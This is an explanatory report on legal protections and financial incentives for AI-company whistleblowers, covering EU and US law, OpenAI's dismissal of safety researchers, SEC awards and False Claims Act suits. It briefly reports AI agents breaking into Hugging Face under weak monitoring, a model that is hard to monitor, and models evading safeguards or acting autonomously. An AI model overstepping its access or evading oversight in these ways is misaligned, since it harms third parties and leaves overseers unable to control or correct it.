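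The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with a danger can itself be illegal. If an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for its actions. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. An employee in Paris or Dublin may therefore have better protection than a colleague in California who raises the same concern. The Californian can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but would probably struggle to use European employment law against a dismissal in San Francisco.

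### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal proposal, would give AI company staff throughout the United States something close to New York's standard. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and a companion bill followed in the House. Grassley's bill would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to Bullock and Arnold, it also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or others steal a company's models.

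An employee who won could get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes litigation costs. The Act also uses the contributing-factor test and voids forced arbitration clauses. Together, these terms would give contingency lawyers reason, for the first time, to consider a federal claim by someone punished for reporting a danger that broke no law, at least if the client had lost a lot of pay.

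Supporters also proposed the Act in 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, one of the few large bills that Congress reliably passes. The Act itself had not become law by autumn 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Gitau and colleagues support the Act but identify several gaps, of which the most serious may be in its wording about danger. An employee would have to show that the danger existed and that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to it, a phrase the bill doesn't define. A company that had added a filter its own engineers considered useless could argue that it had responded, so the whistleblower had no protection. Courts might take years to settle the meaning, and the first few employees to sue would pay for that litigation. Removing the phrase, as Gitau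 and colleagues suggest, would leave a test that federal courts have interpreted for three decades in cases about government employees.

The Act would also leave some outside testers unprotected. Nonprofit evaluators often work with an AI company under a partnership rather than a paid contract, so their researchers aren't the company's employees or contractors. A tester who saw the company report only the flattering results might have no claim if the company retaliated against them for speaking up. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

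The bill also does not fine companies for retaliation, so the only cost to the company is what the employee wins. Gitau and colleagues observe that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. The payout would be 0.01% of that budget. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, and prison terms for managers who deliberately retaliate. Federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliation, but only if the person retaliated against had told law enforcement about a federal offense.

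Fines would deter retaliation, but they would help the employee pay for a lawyer only if the money went to the person harmed, as Ganz and Koch prefer. A 90-day presumption like California's would probably help an individual claim more, because it would raise p, the lawyer's estimate of the chance of winning. If p rose from 40% to 60% in the earlier example, the expected profit on the researcher's claim for earnings and equity would rise from $460,000 to $840,000.

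The Act doesn't protect public disclosure, and its supporters disagree about whether it should. Gitau and colleagues propose the limited protection described earlier. Ganz and Koch advise against it in a guide published the same month, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Both are also among Gitau's co-authors, so the difference may reflect what they think Congress would accept more than what they think is right.

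### OpenAI's dismissals and the problem of proof

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove retaliation. The researchers and the company disagree about what the researchers did and why it mattered to the company.

OpenAI first said publicly that the safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that the company later said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face breach, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

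Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him for his communications with METR. Wang, a program manager, said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

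OpenAI reportedly fired the three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three deny leaking the designs or being behind a September news story about how hard OpenAI's Astra model is to monitor.

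If any of the researchers sued under section 1102.5, they would first have to identify a protected report. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt probably wouldn't qualify, since neither was a government body or an OpenAI employee with power to fix the problem. The researcher would need to point to something they told a manager or an official, and to a law they reasonably thought the company was breaking. The state's suit over Hugging Face might help with the second requirement. A researcher whose job involved catastrophic risk could use SB 53 instead if the warning was serious enough.

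The date of that report would matter a great deal, because OpenAI had dismissed all three by October 1 and California's 90-day presumption would apply to a report made in early July or later. Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July breach, but the House Democrats' account doesn't name them, and their warning would be too old for the presumption. Without it, a researcher would need other evidence of retaliation, such as a manager's message complaining about the warning or an investigation that began just after it.

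OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired the person anyway. A written policy would help, and so would proof that the researcher knew about the policy and broke it. The best evidence might be that the company had fired another employee for the same thing, one who had never complained about safety. OpenAI could also point to security worries unrelated to safety criticism. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

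Each case would depend on different records. If Wang made a request to the IT department, there should be a record of it, and access logs could show whether she opened the executive's email after she no longer needed to. Korbak's case would depend on what OpenAI had authorized him to tell METR. If his instructions were vague, the company would have trouble proving that he clearly violated them, but he would still have to connect his dismissal to a protected report. In Balesni's case, a court could compare the materials he shared with the originals.

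If the Signal messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained secrets. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them is weak evidence of a leak on its own. It could still count against the researchers if a company policy banned disappearing messages for work conversations.

OpenAI might also have had mixed motives, finding a real but minor violation and punishing it severely because it was tired of the person's warnings. Under California's test, the researcher could still win, because the warning needs to be only a contributing factor and OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired the researcher for the violation alone. Evidence about how OpenAI treats other employees would then be crucial, and OpenAI has almost all of it. The twenty House Democrats asked the company in their letter whether it had fired anyone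 else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13. A dismissed employee normally has to file a claim and pay for discovery to get that information.

No retaliation claim by any of the three had become public by early December 2026. They have three years to sue under section 1102.5, and an agency complaint or a private arbitration could begin without public notice.

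## Claiming an SEC reward for a report about AI safety

An insider doesn't need to have lost a job or sued anyone to claim a reward from the SEC. The SEC pays people whose information helps it win a case under the securities laws, which forbid companies from deceiving investors. A report about a safety problem at an AI company can therefore earn a reward only if the company misled investors about the problem.

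### From a tip to a payment

A successful claim goes through six steps:

1. The insider sends the SEC original information, which must come from their own knowledge or analysis. They must do so voluntarily, before the SEC asks them about the subject.
2. If they want to stay anonymous, a lawyer checks their identity and submits the tip for them. The SEC has to learn the person's name before it pays an award.
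3. SEC staff decide whether to investigate. The insider may spend years explaining documents and suggesting witnesses.
4. The SEC wins or settles a case with sanctions of more than $1 million.
5. The SEC posts a notice of the case on its website, and the insider has 90 days to apply for an award.
6. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the insider can contest before the SEC issues a final order. An award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

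If an insider reports a problem internally first and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats it as received on the date of the internal report. An insider who tells a journalist first could lose an award if the SEC opens its investigation because of the article.

People whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally can't claim a reward, which might exclude some AI company staff who check that their employer follows its own safety rules. There are exceptions. In June 2026 the SEC granted 30% of any money it collected to a chief compliance officer who reasonably believed that going straight to the agency was necessary to protect investors, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026). The SEC had not yet collected any money, so the officer might receive nothing.

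The SEC usually pays the maximum share, 30%, when the award is small. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes rules that presume a 30% share if that would come to $5 million or less and the whistleblower did nothing that counts against them, though the agency can pay less to someone who gave only limited help. For larger awards, the SEC considers how significant the information was, how much the person helped, whether investors were still being harmed and whether the person used internal channels. A bigger case can therefore produce a smaller award. For example, 30% of $16 million collected would be $4.8 million, while 20% of $20 million would be $4 million.

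The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, for taking part in the misconduct and for interfering with internal reporting systems. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for interference. In July 2026 it gave about $3.5 million to someone who had waited at least 27 months to report, including about a year after hiring a lawyer. An AI researcher who waits for shares to vest before reporting could also have an award reduced for delay. If the SEC collected $10 million, cutting the award from 30% to 20% of that sum would cost the researcher $1 million before fees and tax.

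### The odds, and why awards fell

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, or one person for every 530 tips. But two people sent about 14,000 of those tips. Excluding their tips, the ratio was about one in 230. In fiscal 2025, the ratio was about one in 310.

An engineer with internal documents should have much better odds than the average person who sends a tip, because many tips come from people who have lost money or have only a suspicion. But even if the SEC wins the case, an award isn't guaranteed. In fiscal 2025 the SEC approved awards for 48 people and denied claims from 275, so about 15% succeeded. Some of those denied had nothing to do with the case they applied for. The SEC also barred five claimants from the program that year.

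| Fiscal year | People given awards | Total awarded | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The 2026 figures come from the SEC's annual report of November 16, as summarized in Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The earlier figures come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

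Comparisons with 2023 exaggerate the decline, because one person received about $279 million that year. The other 67 recipients averaged $4.8 million each. The SEC also paid out far more in 2025 than it newly awarded. It paid $171 million, mostly for earlier awards, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026).

Even so, new awards did fall in 2025. Outten & Golden attribute this mainly to new enforcement priorities and a shortage of staff, since the SEC's headcount fell 17% while tips rose 8%. For the people who read the tips, the increase was larger than 8%, because tips from everyone except the two prolific senders rose from about 11,000 to 15,000.

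Gordon Schnell, a whistleblower lawyer, thinks the SEC also became stricter about who qualifies for an award and how much they get. In Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026), he points to a run of more than thirty orders that denied any award. Wanamaker reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (2026) that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. Schnell expected the strictness to be temporary. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, seemed to expect the same, since he expressed "cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Both men work for firms that represent whistleblowers, so they have a reason to encourage people to come forward.

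The rebound in 2026 suggests that disruption and a backlog explain much of the 2025 figure. But three people got nearly 90% of the $88 million the SEC had awarded by August 10, and 14 others got less than $500,000 each. Small awards don't prove that the SEC has become less generous, because a $400,000 award could be the full 30% of $1.33 million, and the SEC often redacts the percentage.

Awards may fall again over the next few years because they depend on sanctions. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in those cases (SEC, 2026). Even if whistleblowers had contributed to every case and the SEC collected every dollar, their awards would total only $110 million to $329 million. The SEC's leaders say they don't measure success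 by enforcement figures and consider the year a starting point, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

### When a safety problem is securities fraud

To bring a securities case over a safety problem, the SEC normally has to show that the company told investors something false or misleading and that the statement was material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect, so even an unlikely accident can be material if it could ruin the company.

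The misleading statement can be about just one part of the business. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to a whistleblower whose information helped it act against a company that had misled investors about the success of one unit, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Three invented examples show how the same test applies to AI safety.

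**A false claim about testing.** A company selling shares says in its prospectus that it tests every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. An engineer knows the company skipped the test for its best-selling model. This is the most promising of the three cases because the claim is specific and internal records can disprove it. The SEC can bring some charges for carelessness in a share offering, so it may not need to prove that executives lied. It would still have to show that investors cared about the claim, for example because a failed test would have delayed the release. A vague statement such as "we take safety seriously" would probably not be enough.

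Even if the SEC wins such a case, the whistleblower might not receive an award. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers $225,000 and $175,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Both fines were far below the $1 million threshold for an award.

If thieves copied a company's most valuable model and executives told nobody, the silence alone might not be fraud, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a pure omission doesn't violate the SEC's main antifraud rule. But the company would risk SEC penalties if it told investors that a theft "could" happen when one already had. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for describing the misuse of user data as a possibility when it knew of a real case. The company formerly known as Yahoo paid $35 million in 2018 for failing to disclose a huge data breach. A 2023 rule also requires listed companies to report a cyberattack within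 four business days of deciding that it was material.

These cases can be hard to win. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security before and after a major hack. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

If a company tells investors that its new model can plan serious cyberattacks and that the model's safeguards often fail, then releases it anyway, it hasn't deceived them. The SEC therefore has no case, and an insider who reports the danger gets no reward, however serious it is. This means a company can reduce its legal risk by warning investors more fully, without making the model safer. The SEC could have a case if later tests showed that the model was much more dangerous and the company kept repeating the old description.

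Even in the first two examples, the SEC would punish the deception. It could fine the company and make it correct its statements, but has no general power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Private companies and public listings

The ban on deceiving investors also covers private companies that sell shares. The SEC subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023, when it was private, to find out whether it had misled investors around Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive. TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors* explains that the SEC could investigate because OpenAI raises money from outside investors. In 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million through false claims about its AI.

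Employees can be investors too. A private company that grants its staff more than $10 million of shares or options in a year must generally give them financial statements and a description of the risks. An insider may therefore have personally received a misleading statement.

Proving a case against a private company can be harder than against a public one. Private companies make fewer statements to investors, often in confidential presentations that engineers never see, so an insider may know about a safety problem but not what the company told investors. A successful case may also pay the insider little or nothing. Theranos, a private blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million with false claims about its technology, but its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, paid $500,000 to settle the SEC's case in 2018. That settlement alone would have been too small to qualify for an award.

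A public listing makes it easier to connect a safety problem to a statement made to investors. The company has to publish a prospectus, then annual and quarterly reports that its top executives certify, and anyone can compare these with what happened inside the company. A sharp fall in the share price when the truth comes out is also good evidence that investors cared about the problem. More AI companies are moving toward a listing. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed within days of Anthropic in June 2026, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, was about to start trading.

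### Agreements that block reports to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids hindering anyone from telling the agency about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can violate the rule. The SEC also uses it against agreements that make employees ask permission before reporting or give up any award.

In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for the wording of its agreement, though it knew of nobody the agreement had kept from reporting. Enforcement peaked in 2024. That January, JPMorgan paid a record $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency unprompted. In September, seven companies paid a total of just over $3 million, and most of the fines were too small to support an award.

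The SEC has since shown much less interest in enforcing Rule 21F-17, and its whistleblower report for fiscal 2025 mentions no cases under it. The rule remains in force, so an insider can still rely on it when deciding whether to contact the agency, but companies have less reason to fear a fine for a contract that violates it. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, which doesn't cover reports to anyone else.

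OpenAI's exit agreements led to a complaint under the rule. On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, about a formal complaint they had filed. They alleged four problems in OpenAI's agreements:

- the ban on criticizing the company had no exception for reports to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
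- employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret;
- employees had to give up payments that Congress meant whistleblowers to receive.

The lawyers asked for an investigation even if OpenAI had already improved its contracts. KBR's case supports that request, since the SEC fined KBR despite its promise to change the wording. The lawyers also wanted OpenAI fined for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Whistleblower Network News reported that their firm argued the rules cover private companies as well as listed ones.

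Senator Grassley received a copy of the whistleblowers' letter. He said OpenAI's practices seemed to have a "chilling effect" on people's right to speak up and receive compensation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and for the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023.

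The SEC had not announced any action on the complaint by early December 2026. It normally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without saying so, so the public can't tell whether it rejected the complaint, dropped it or is still working on it. If it imposed a fine as large as JPMorgan's, the whistleblowers could receive between $1.8 million and $5.4 million.

### What an award would be worth

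The table shows what an insider could expect to receive from three sizes of case. The two larger sanctions match what Yahoo and Facebook paid. The award is the presumed 30% of the sanction in the smallest case and 20% in the others. The lawyer takes a third of the award, and tax takes 40% of the rest. The SEC doesn't report how long payment takes on average, so the table assumes six years, with four for the investigation and any lawsuit and two for the award claim. It discounts the payment by 5% a year.

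| | $10 million collected | $35 million collected | $100 million collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Award | $3 million | $7 million | $20 million |
| After the lawyer's share | $2 million | $4.7 million | $13.3 million |
| After tax | $1.2 million | $2.8 million | $8 million |
| Value today | $895,000 | $2.1 million | $6 million |
| Expected value at a 5% chance | $45,000 | $104,000 | $298,000 |

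The 5% is a guess for a well-documented tip from an insider. It assumes a 25% chance that the SEC investigates seriously, a 30% chance that the investigation leads to a large enough sanction, and a 70% chance that the award claim then succeeds. The rate for ordinary tips is about 0.4%, less than a tenth of that. At the ordinary rate, the $10 million case would be worth less than $4,000. The chance is probably lower for the largest case than for the others, since sanctions of $100 million are rare.

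The $10 million case would cover less than half of the earlier contractor's expected cost of $99,000 and about 2% of the researcher's $1.915 million. The contractor would need an 11% chance of an award to break even. The researcher couldn't break even in that case even if the award were certain.

An anonymous tip could change this by lowering the cost. Suppose anonymity cut the chance of retaliation from 40% to 10%, and a lawyer took the case for a share of the award instead of charging by the hour. The contractor's expected cost would fall to $6,000, which the $45,000 would easily cover. The researcher's would fall to $460,000, still more than the expected award from the $100 million case. The lawyer would need to choose cases carefully, because a 5% chance of a $1 million fee in six years is worth about $37,000 today, or roughly 90 hours of work at $400 an hour.

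Anonymity may also protect insiders less at an AI company than at a bank with thousands of traders. If only four people saw a test result, the company could probably guess who reported it, and the researcher's chance of retaliation would be much closer to the original 40%.

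## Suing under the False Claims Act over an AI safety problem

An AI company that sells to the federal government can owe the government money for lying about safety, even if the company never misled an investor. An insider who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf by bringing a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. Unlike an SEC tip, the suit can go ahead even if officials decide not to pursue it. But the insider can't count on staying anonymous, because the complaint normally becomes public eventually.

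### From a sealed complaint to a payment

The insider's lawyer files the complaint in federal court and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. Courts generally don't let people bring these suits without a lawyer. The complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days, so the company usually doesn't know about it and the insider can't discuss it publicly. Judges can extend the seal for good cause and often do. The investigations in Dey and colleagues' study averaged 409 days.

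Keeping a False Claims Act complaint secret works better for a fraud that has already happened than for a danger that is still growing. An insider who thinks a model could cause harm within weeks would need to separately warn the agency using it.

If the government joins the suit when the seal ends, its lawyers take over and the insider gets 15% to 25% of any recovery. If it declines, the insider can continue alone and receive 25% to 30% of any recovery. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 was roughly $14,000 to $29,000. Each invoice can count as a separate claim. Most successful cases settle for less than the full amount.

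Lawyers usually take these suits for a contingency fee, often 30% to 40% of the award. If the suit succeeds, the company must also pay the insider's reasonable legal fees, and the insider's agreement with the lawyer determines whether that money reduces the contingency fee. If the government declined to join the suit and the company wins, a judge can order the insider to pay the company's legal fees, but only if the suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass.

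The government can also end a suit it declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, which ran some of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She repeatedly told her supervisors about breaches of the trial rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued in January 2021, and the government declined to join. It later asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that her claims were weak, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden officials with requests for evidence. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13, nearly six years after she filed. The government could also seek to dismiss an AI insider's suit if the administration wanted the military to adopt the model at issue quickly.

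Jackson lost her retaliation claim too. The False Claims Act offers employees, contractors and agents reinstatement and double back pay after retaliation, but it protects only efforts to stop fraud on the government. The trial judge found that she hadn't adequately alleged that she made such an effort, or that Ventavia knew of one. An engineer who tells a manager only that a model is unsafe could lose for the same reason. If the company has told a government customer that the model is safe, the engineer would be safer saying that in writing as well.

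### How much the suits recover

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits accounted for $5.3 billion of the more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments that year. More than $5.7 billion of the total came from health care cases.

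The government may never collect some of this money, because about $2.8 billion of it comes from three verdicts that are under appeal, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers get their share only once the government collects, which may explain why Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) called the year's whistleblower awards "remarkably low". In fiscal 2024, when total recoveries were less than half as large, whistleblowers received a little over $400 million.

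The verdicts under appeal also make continuing alone look almost as good as having the government join. Declined cases brought in $2.29 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* by TAF Coalition, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers. Joined cases brought in about $3 billion. But two of the verdicts under appeal, for $1.6 billion and $289 million, make up more than 80% of the declined total. Without those two and the third, which was in a joined case, joined cases brought in about $2.1 billion and declined cases about $400 million.

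The gap per suit is much wider, because the government declines most suits. It joined only 18% of those that Dey and colleagues studied. If that rate still holds, the average joined suit recovers more than twenty times as much as the average declined one. This is partly because the government picks the stronger cases. Still, for an insider deciding whether to sue, the chance that the government joins matters more than the larger share of the recovery available if it doesn't.

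### What an AI case would need

A False Claims Act case over AI would need a sale to the government. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon left out Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models.

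The contract price also affects how much a suit can recover. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. Damages under the Act are three times the government's loss, so a suit over a $1 loss would recover only $3 plus the penalties.

The company must also have made a false statement connected to the sale, for example about safety, security or testing. The statement could be in an invoice, a certificate or the bid for the contract. If a lie won the contract, every later invoice can count as a false claim. As in a securities case, the statement should be specific enough to disprove with internal records.

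The insider would then have to show that the company knew the statement was false. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth both count as knowledge, so the insider would not have to prove that anyone intended to defraud the government. An email telling the sales team that the model had failed its test would be strong evidence. A disagreement among engineers about whether the test was good enough would be much weaker evidence, and such disagreements are common in AI safety.

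Finally, the statement must have been capable of influencing the government's decision to pay, which can be the hardest part. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a requirement doesn't meet this test just because the contract calls it a condition of payment. It also said that if the government pays in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter. If an agency learned that a model had failed its safety tests and kept paying for it, the company would have a good defense.

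### Cybersecurity settlements as a precedent

The Justice Department already uses the Act against companies that misstate how secure their products are. Mocho, Fuentes and Supple (2026), in *Government Contracts Enforcement*, count nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, worth more than $52 million in total, an average of about $5.8 million. A health benefits administrator and its parent company paid $11.2 million over claims that they had falsely certified compliance with security requirements.

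The genomics company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies systems with known vulnerabilities. The former employee who brought the suit received $1.9 million, or about 19%. The Justice Department argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. That argument would help AI insiders who report a danger before it causes harm. Similarly, a supplier of military parts settled for $15.7 million over allegations that its parts didn't meet testing requirements.

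These cases settled, so they are better evidence of what the department will pursue than of what a judge would accept. Cybersecurity has detailed written standards that many government contracts require companies to follow. AI safety has fewer such standards, so it is harder to prove that a statement about it was false. An engineer who knows that a company lied about protecting its model from theft would have a case much like the existing ones. Believing that the model might deceive its users would not be enough for a similar case unless the company had told the government that it had tested for deception.

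The public can't tell how many AI safety suits are already under way, because new complaints are sealed.

### An invented contract

Suppose an agency pays an AI company $40 million over two years for a model that helps its staff find software flaws. The company certifies that outside experts tried to make the model carry out attacks and that it fixed every serious problem they found. But the experts found two serious problems that the company never fixed, and an engineer has the test report.

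The government's loss is the difference in value between what it paid for and what it got. If the agency would have paid 25% less for the model with those problems, the loss is $10 million. Tripling it gives $30 million, and penalties of $20,000 on each of 24 monthly invoices add $480,000. The company might settle for $20 million if the government had joined the suit, and for perhaps $10 million if the engineer were suing alone.

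The table assumes that the lawyer takes 40% of the award, plus any legal fees the company pays separately, and that the whistleblower pays 40% tax on the rest. It also discounts future payments by 5% a year.

| | Government joins | Government declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement | $20 million | $10 million |
| Engineer's share | 20%, or $4 million | 28%, or $2.8 million |
| After the lawyer's fee | $2.4 million | $1.68 million |
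| After tax | $1.44 million | $1.01 million |
| Years until payment | 5 | 7 |
| Value today | $1.13 million | $716,000 |

If the engineer had an 18% chance of the first outcome and a 5% chance of the second, the suit would be worth about $239,000. The 18% again comes from Dey and colleagues, and the 5% is a guess. Both chances may be lower for an AI safety case, which would be less familiar to prosecutors than a billing case. If they were a quarter as large, the suit would be worth about $60,000.

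With a contingency lawyer, the expected cost for the contractor in the earlier example would be $24,000, which even $60,000 would cover. The researcher's expected cost would be $1.84 million. If the expected reward grew in proportion to the contract's value, a suit at the higher odds would cover that cost only if the contract were worth at least about $308 million. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each.

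The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the model was worthless to the agency, the loss would be the full $40 million and the engineer's expected award would be about four times as large. If the agency would have paid the same price anyway, there might be no loss to triple. The company would also argue that its statement hadn't influenced the payment, an argument that could defeat the whole claim.

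### What the Act leaves out

Much of what worries AI insiders has nothing to do with a government purchase. A company doesn't make a false claim to the government by lying to consumers about its chatbot, or by running a dangerous experiment on a model it uses only for research. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, an employee who knew about the poor monitoring would have needed to find a false statement about that monitoring to a government customer in order to sue under the Act.

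The Act also doesn't cover dangers the company made no promise about. If the contract requires tests for cyberattacks and the engineer discovers that the model gives good advice on making a biological virus, the company may have delivered what it promised. Even a successful suit recovers only money. The agency could cancel its contract, but the company could keep selling the model to everyone else.

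State laws cover a few of the cases that the federal act doesn't. California has its own false claims act, which covers sales to state and local bodies and pays whistleblowers up to 50% of the money recovered if officials decline to join the lawsuit. It could apply to a chatbot sold to a public university, but it still requires a false claim for public money.

### Reporting duties for defense contractors

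Congress could widen the Act's reach without amending it, by making AI companies tell the government more. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that they would have to disclose:

- their security measures and who has access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
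- past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other worrying behavior by their models;
- national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct, within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. This requirement could matter most to insiders, because at present a company can avoid lying about a model's behavior by not mentioning it. Under the bill, a company that saw a model evade its safeguards in February and left this out of its March certification would have made a false statement, which an engineer could prove with the February logs.

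A false certification would violate the False Claims Act only if it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Pentagon could make this easier to prove by refusing to pay companies that hadn't certified. The seven-day deadline is also weaker than it looks, since a company could take weeks to decide that a problem was material.

Banks says the bill would help the Pentagon stop insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or sabotage a model. Companies might respond by watching their staff more closely, which could expose whistleblowers as well as spies. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

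### The constitutional challenge

The Supreme Court might eventually end qui tam suits. The current challenge began with a suit that Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, filed in 2019. She accused her employer and related companies of submitting false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance program. The government declined to join. In 2024 a federal trial judge dismissed the suit, ruling that the Act's qui tam provisions were unconstitutional. No other court had struck them down, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

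The Constitution says that the President appoints "Officers of the United States". The judge reasoned that a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf is such an officer, because enforcing federal law is a significant government power and the role is permanent no matter who fills it. The President hadn't appointed Zafirov, so she had no authority to sue.

The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. Its opinion, reproduced in full in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), holds that an officer must have a continuing position and that a whistleblower doesn't have one. The whistleblower's role lasts for one case, pays at most once and can't be transferred to a successor. The judges compared whistleblowers to a nineteenth-century surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee as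 they came to him, and who the Supreme Court had decided wasn't an officer.

The Eleventh Circuit didn't decide whether whistleblowers use significant government power, and it sent the defendants' two other arguments back to the trial judge. One is that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so Congress can't give any of it to a private person. The other is that the President can't supervise whistleblowers well enough to ensure that the law is faithfully carried out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argues in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* that qui tam suits take law enforcement out of the President's control.

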